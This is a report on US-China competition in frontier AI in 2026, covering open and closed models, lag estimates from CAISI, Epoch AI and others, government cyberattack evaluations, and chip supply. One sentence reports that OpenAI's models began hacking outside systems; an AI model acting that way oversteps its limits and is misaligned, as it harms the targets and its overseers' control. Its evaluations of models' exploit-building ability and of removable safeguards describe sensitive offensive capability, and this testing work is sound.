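# US-China competition in frontier AI in 2026: capabilities, computing power, stock-market listings and safety

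## Who is competing, and for what

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that work through long tasks by themselves. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX. Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax. In 2026 several of these companies also began to compete for investors' money by selling shares on stock exchanges.

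The competitors in frontier AI do not all want the same thing, and the American and Chinese industries differ in how they release their models. American officials nonetheless usually call the rivalry a race. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that it would have a winner and a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

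### Open and closed models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability publicly available at the time. Its core is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or a programming interface.

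In Brookings' podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT, compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how open these models are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covered sixteen notable open releases and found none that disclosed its training data as the standard definition of open source requires. Someone who downloads the weights has a finished model and can modify it, but could not recreate it from scratch.

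Licences also vary: DeepSeek lets anyone use, modify and resell its models, while Moonshot requires a separate agreement from larger businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). Kimi K3 is free to download but not cheap to run. It is too large for an ordinary computer and needs advanced chips in a data centre (Chris McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations). Moonshot's own service charges $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than some versions of the American flagship models cost.

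Open weights free users from dependence on a supplier, which matters to European governments that fear an American company could one day cut them off. Open weights also take control away from the developer. McGuire pointed out that anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards fairly easily, which matters more as models become more capable.

### The developers

| Developer | Main models | Weights |
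|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Closed |
| OpenAI | GPT, the models behind ChatGPT | Frontier models closed; a separate gpt-oss series is open |
| Google | Gemini | Frontier models closed; the smaller Gemma models are open |
| Meta | Llama, later Muse | A mixture of open and closed |
| SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI | Grok | Sold as a service; xAI published the first Grok's weights in 2024 |
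| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V and R series | Open |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Open, with conditions for large businesses |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | GLM | Open, with conditions on some versions |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Many models open; the largest "Max" models closed |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M series | Open, with conditions for large businesses |

Chinese developers lean towards open weights and American ones towards closed, but there are exceptions on both sides. Meta became known for its open Llama models, released from February 2023, then mixed open releases with closed ones, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) recounted. It returned to open weights in August 2026. Meta can afford to give models away because it earns its money from advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend far more on selling access. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*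 (2026), the strongest American open-weight model in early December came from Amazon.

China's AI industry is also less concentrated than America's. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted only three American companies truly at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) against dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul regards this spread as a strength, since the failure of one or two companies would not remove China from the contest. It is probably also a drawback when advanced chips are scarce, because dozens of developers have to share them.

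### What it takes to build and run a model

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train models, run research experiments and serve users. In training, thousands of chips work in parallel for long periods to set a model's weights. Edelman estimated that a frontier training run could cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Serving users, known as inference, means running the finished model for each request. The cost of inference grows with the number of customers and the length of their tasks, so agents that work for hours are especially expensive. A company short of chips must choose between improving its next model and serving the customers of its current one.

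American developers have long bet on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as their makers add parameters, data and training compute. In *Two Loops*, a paper from a US congressional advisory commission, Luong (2026) compared the largest training runs of 2025 for which figures were public. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, some 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max (about 1.5 × 10²⁵). Luong also stressed the importance of knowing how to choose and clean data, design the computing infrastructure, and keep a training run going when chips fail. Companies guard this knowledge as trade secrets, but part of it can leak through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

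Safety investment is the money, staff, compute and time that a developer spends on reducing harm from its models. Delaying a release counts, because the finished model earns nothing while rivals catch up. In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped releasing a new model over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress" and sometimes chose not to train a model at all, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. The New York Times reported that same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

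### Four contests called one race

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, said in the Brookings discussion that the idea of an AI race "flattens everything". People use "AI race" to mean at least four contests, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another.

Most comparisons of the two countries concern their most capable models, and here the United States leads. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 the top ten models on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis were all American, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth. The same model had ranked fourth before the company made the index's tests harder in late October. Such rankings depend heavily on what the testers choose to measure. Raschka found the same Kimi model only about three months behind on another of the company's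 indices.

The US and China are also competing to spread AI through their economies, a separate contest that Chinese policymakers care about most. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke observed that the government's 2025 plan for spreading AI through industry and services never mentions human-level AI. Open weights help Chinese developers in this contest. Chan told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. American companies, though, earn far more from their models. Downloads and revenue are both weaker evidence of use than they appear, because a downloaded model may never be used and revenue excludes everyone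 who runs a free model on their own machines.

AI is also used in the physical world, where Chan expects China to innovate faster. China has the world's largest manufacturing industry and the deepest supply chain for robot parts, and robots working in factories generate data for training the next ones. Chan expects the United States to stay ahead in software.

A third meaning is military advantage. This depends on what armed forces put into service, which no public model ranking measures. The US Defense Department's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The heads of Palantir and Scale AI were among those pressing for more. They warned of China's progress, and their companies won lucrative defence contracts. Their commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence,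 though it does not make the warnings false. A capable model does have direct military value in hacking, so Chan, who is generally sceptical of race talk, still wants the United States to keep its lead there. Edelman worried more about accidents. If an automated air-defence system shot down a plane and nobody could explain why, commanders on both sides might have too little time to stop a conflict that neither wanted.

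Another goal is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Many in the field expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any mental task a person can, to come first. Chan said that American developers focus strongly on AGI and are racing one another to reach it as much as they are racing China, while Chinese companies mostly have other priorities. But DeepSeek wants to be a "driving force" in developing AGI, and Z.ai planned to spend the proceeds of a share sale in mainland China on the same goal, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). Differences in terminology also complicate the comparison. Luong noted that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers in official documents to broadly capable AI, with no claim that it equals a human mind. In September, Trump signed an order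 telling the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it had written "AI".

The value of a lead depends on what the competition is for. A factory owner loses little by using a model three months behind the best. But if the first superintelligence gave its owner a lasting and decisive advantage, a three-month lead could determine who wins, and any delay for safety would look very risky. Edelman doubts there will be a single decisive moment, saying that no switch will flip when AGI arrives. Whether there will be such a moment is one of the main points of disagreement about how dangerous the competition is.

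### From DeepSeek-R1 to December 2026

- **January 2025:** DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before it answers. It came close to the American frontier despite US limits on chip sales to China, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value.
- **April 2026:** DeepSeek released V4-Pro, on 24 April according to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models*.
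- **June 2026:** SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, listed its shares.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Kimi K3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* declared the American lead all but erased. McGuire, citing a joint US and British government assessment of its hacking ability, thought that it was still months behind.
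- **September 2026:** During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Musk signed a voluntary White House accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. No Chinese company took part.
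- **November 2026:** Anthropic listed its shares. Its prospectus, which had leaked in September, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
- **December 2026:** Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led those with open weights.

### From capital to safety

This report covers money, chips and safety together because each affects the next. Developers need capital to buy computing power. Chan told Congress in April that Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Developers without enough data centres can rent them, sometimes from a competitor. Anthropic, for example, struck a deal with SpaceX for computing capacity. Edelman said the deal made SpaceX's share sale more attractive.

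Capability depends on both compute and know-how. If compute alone determined capability, a 33-fold difference in training compute would be hard to reconcile with a gap of only months. Chinese developers must therefore be making up much of the difference in other ways, whether through their own engineering or by learning from American models.

Rivalry over capability affects how much developers spend on safety. In response to the White House accord, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center blamed "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions at frontier developers and called for legal liability and regulation. Trump gave America's lead as a reason not to cooperate much with China, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" OpenAI's actions that week don't fully fit either view. It held back a model, and Altman said it would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but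 it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

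## How far Chinese models trail American ones

By most public estimates, the best Chinese models of 2026 were between two and eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ partly because the gap changed during the year, and much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests. Chinese models nearly matched American ones on exam questions but fell well short on long practical tasks, such as breaking into a computer network.

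### How to compute a lag

Researchers usually express the gap as a capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower's model matching it. They calculate the lag by finding when a leading model first scored at least as high as the follower's model on some scale.

Raschka measured the lag as of 3 December 2026 using the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, at the beginning of September, a lag of about three months. Anthropic had since released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

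The lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current score. Its calculation does not use the 31-point gap between 337 and 368, so Moonshot might need much more or much less than 93 days to reach 368.

The lag also depends on which dates are used, and ranges from 52 to 93 days for the same two models. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and grew to 93 because 29 more days passed without a better open-weight model. Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) that Moonshot had already unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and counting from that day gives 52 days.

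When their weights were published, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) trailed the leading American models by 130 days, Kimi K3 (July 2026) by 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64. The gap appears to be shrinking, but three releases are limited evidence. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, so open-weight models had come about this close before.

Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. In December 2026 this also compared China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight model, Kimi, was Chinese and the strongest closed ones were American. The comparison would overstate China's lag if a closed Chinese model were better than Kimi, as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max may be.

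### One scale for many tests

Measuring the lag between Chinese and American models requires a single score for each model. When testers give models different tests, a plain average favors the models given easier ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, therefore uses item response theory, a technique that psychologists developed for human exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from the same results.

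CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula. A model with ability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ and succeeds with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve is rated as hard, and a model that solves hard tasks gets a high ability score even if it hasn't taken every test. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted its scale to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

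CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the leading model solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A model 400 points lower has odds of 0.4, so it solves the task about 29% of the time (0.4 / 1.4).

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and V4 Pro at 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 22% of the time. To estimate the lag, CAISI looked for an older American model at V4 Pro's level and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight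 months earlier.

The method's main weakness is that it reduces each model's ability to one number. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score somewhere in between, which is a poor measure of either skill. The measured gap therefore depends heavily on how the subjects are weighted. In its V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI weighted five subjects equally: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A tester who gave most of the weight to mathematics would have found almost no gap.

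The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index in much the same way, but uses whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates these jointly with the models' abilities. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A small error in Epoch's scores can produce a large error in the estimated lag in months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. Counting back to Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, the lag would have been counted from GPT-5 and would have exceeded eight months. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which easily includes a score two points lower.

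### The estimates side by side

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Epoch also found that open-weight models since January 2026 were an average of four months behind the best closed models. The two averages cover different periods and different sets of models, so the smaller second figure does not by itself show that China is catching up.

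In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which looked only at hacking ability, reported that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Other organisations give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of 3% in October.

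| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Stanford University's AI Index | Best model from each country | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Chinese and American models | 6% |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
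| October 2026 | China Daily | Top models from each country | About 3% |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Average since 2023 | Epoch AI | Chinese models | 7 months |
| Average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | 4 months |

The percentage gaps are the least informative figures here. Earlier editions of Stanford's index compared the countries using a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, which produces ratings like those of chess players. These ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. If the top rating were 1,500, a gap of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. This small edge in popularity may be a very poor guide to which model can finish a week's work on a large program.

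Each tester's figures are more useful when compared with its own earlier ones. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, to six for GLM-5.2, released in June. UK AISI put the lag at 6–10 months through most of 2025 and more recently at 4–7 months. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9% in May, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. All three estimates fell, so the gap probably narrowed in the first half of 2026, though its size is harder to determine.

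### Why the tests disagree

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 illustrate most of the disagreement about how far Chinese models trail American ones. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and offered only to selected organisations.

| Test | What it involves | Availability | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 97.8% | 95.0% |
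| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Public | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | Public | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | Public | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into working attacks | Public | 21.4% | 57.2% |

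GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview on PortBench, but their GPQA scores differed by only 1.5 points, which is less than the margin of error.

One reason is saturation. When the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Under item response theory, if a model solves a task 80% of the time, a model 400 points weaker solves it 29% of the time, a gap of 51 percentage points. On an easier task that the stronger model solves 99% of the time, the weaker one succeeds 91% of the time, so the same difference in ability produces a gap of only eight percentage points. Percentage gaps between countries will therefore shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the lag stays the same.

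Another reason is contamination. Questions and answers from public tests circulate on the internet and can end up in a model's training data without anyone intending to cheat. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Developers can also tune a model towards well-known tests, because customers and journalists look at those scores. Private tests guard against both problems. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published the tasks.

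Contamination alone does not explain the pattern, though, because GLM-5.2 trailed badly on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which are both public. Like PortBench, they require the model to work through many steps with software tools, and even the best models are still some way short of a perfect score on all three. A benchmark's difficulty probably matters at least as much as its secrecy. Distillation could also leave a model stronger on familiar questions than on long tasks.

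Developers' own results tend to flatter their models. In its technical report, DeepSeek rated V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time, while CAISI found it level with the eight-month-old GPT-5. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, but the two differed in which other tests they ran. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics contest, but scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that the independent ARC Prize Foundation keeps largely private.

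Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as a coding model. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight coding model, but GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Scores from different versions of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which is separate from the Progress Index, cannot be compared, because Artificial Analysis replaces the tests as models master them. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both stood at 60 in August, according to SemiAnalysis. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, scored 55 on a ten-test version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The score almost certainly fell because the tests had changed, not because Moonshot had made its model worse.

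K3.1 Pro, which had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its launch, fell from fourth place to twelfth after the October revision. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Harder tests are likely to spread the leading models further apart, but Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime, so the revision probably explains only part of the fall.

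### Is CAISI a neutral judge?

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers American limits on chip exports to China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. The article also noted that the gap widened over time in CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro but held roughly steady in the Artificial Analysis index.

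The centre's earlier work gives some support to this suspicion, because its 2025 announcement about DeepSeek reads more like a case against a competitor than a laboratory report. CAISI said it had found "shortcomings and risks" in DeepSeek's models, which lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models.

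Outsiders cannot check whether PortBench happens to suit American models, because they cannot see its tasks. CAISI said in May that it would describe the test in depth later. CAISI also caps the amount of text a model may process in each task, so Chinese models that reason at greater length could reach the limit before they finish.

However, CAISI took several steps that helped the Chinese developers. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. In the mathematics tests it used Z.ai's own prompt; GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. For V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results. It also reported findings that favoured China, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

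The best evidence that the uneven pattern is real comes from Z.ai. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported the company's own scores for its next model. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and verify flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%, a gap Z.ai had no reason to exaggerate.

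CAISI's rankings by subject therefore seem sound. Its single figure for the overall lag deserves less confidence, because it depends on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them, and another competent tester could have chosen differently.

### Hacking ability

Governments have tested AI models' hacking ability more thoroughly than any other, and the results show most clearly how far Chinese models trail American ones on hard practical tasks. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, including Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A week after Kimi K3's release in July, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

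The institutes ran ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running any code on the target machine.

Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit in a study of cyberattack ability, while the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76%. The American models reached the final and most dangerous stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

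In CAISI's tests earlier that month, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, had scored 40.7% on ExploitBench. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, Kimi K3 was at least twelve weeks behind on this skill. They are not perfectly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier round, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives its score in the later round as 24.4%.

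The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. The later steps are harder, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explained, so step 17 is less than halfway through the work.

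An average also hides how much the attempts varied. Kimi K3 took over the entire network in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine ended at around step 15 on average. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so on this test the practical difference between the countries was smaller than the averages suggest. However, the network was an easy target, with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that its designers had deliberately left.

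The institutes called their assessment preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score was based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so an ordinary customer would have met more refusals.

UK AISI's wider testing, summarised by Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, found a similar difference between short and long tasks. On 70 tests of specific hacking skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months before it. On the longer task, "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Chinese models seem to gain individual skills sooner than the ability to combine them over a long operation.

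Z.ai then closed much of the gap in two months. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) likened the model's ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if governments see Chinese open weights as dangerous. But the comparison looks fair, because Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison implies a lag of about four months.

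Two later tests support this. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

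By early December, the US government had published no tests of Chinese models newer than GLM-5.3. The September assessment of that model was the latest model evaluation listed by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The list had nothing on Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max or DeepSeek's V4.1 models. Public evidence on the strongest Chinese models of late 2026 comes mainly from commercial indices and the developers themselves.

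### Models that nobody outside has seen

Every estimate so far compares models that outsiders could test. Developers finish models before they release them, and never release some of them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software, so a tester who counts it will conclude that American models reached its level of capability earlier than a tester who counts only models on general sale.

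A model can also improve without changing its name. In UK AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview took over "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

The true gap between two developers equals the public lag, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did. Kimi K3.1 Pro's public lag was 64 days. If Anthropic had kept Claude Fable 5.1 private for 60 days and Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro private for 20, the true gap would have been 104 days. With the holding times reversed, it would have been 24 days.

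Those holding times are invented, because the companies do not publish the real ones. American developers have announced more often than Chinese ones that they were holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did in September. Public estimates are therefore somewhat more likely to understate the American lead than to overstate it. But a Chinese company could also be holding back a better model, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

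## Computing power: chips, export controls and data centres

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Most estimates put Chinese models two to eight months behind American ones, less than the roughly twenty months that a simple calculation from the computing gap would predict. Chinese developers make up part of their shortfall in computing power by renting American chips in other countries, which a US rule of November 2026 is meant to stop.

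### How much compute each country has

Researchers compare different chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that first shipped in 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit excludes memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, whose software is less mature.

Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the AI Index, put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and domestic production figures to divide the total among countries. It found that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Smugglers have reason to mislabel shipments, so China's share is more likely to be too low than too high.

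Chinese companies also use chips outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power, including rented cloud services, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total. The 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Epoch AI estimates from records of chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. No comparable figure exists for Alibaba or ByteDance, because Epoch AI groups all mainland Chinese buyers together and leaves out smuggled chips. The companies that own chips are also not always the ones using them, since most frontier developers rent (Epoch AI, *Data on AI Chip Owners*, 2026).

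The gap between individual American and Chinese data centres is wider than the gap between the two countries' total computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has more than a million H100-equivalents.

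Training runs differ the most, by a factor of 33 in Luong's comparison for 2025. This ratio is also the least certain, because few developers disclose how much computing power they use and the largest Chinese runs may be secret.

### The supply chain, step by step

**Chip design.** Nvidia leads, and Huawei is its main Chinese rival. According to a comparison by Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. At a more common level of precision, the Ascend is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. If the Ascend costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, Nvidia's advantage shrinks to 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, and the two chips have equal memory bandwidth per dollar.

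Software widens the gap further, because developers have spent years tuning their programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is hard to work with. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan reported more success, saying it had trained a trillion-parameter model in an all-Chinese training run on 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined whether that claim was plausible in August 2026.

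**Fabrication.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and China's best manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy them. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes each layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

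Yield, the share of chips that work, falls exponentially as chips get larger. If defects are scattered at random with density D, the probability that a chip of area A has none is e^(−DA). Huawei used pieces of silicon of 6.65 cm² in its 2025 chip and shrank them to about 4 cm² for the Ascend 950, probably because it now depends more on SMIC. At an invented rate of one defect per five square centimetres, that change would raise the yield from 26% to 45%.

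**Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supplied the HBM in Huawei's 2025 chip. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume.

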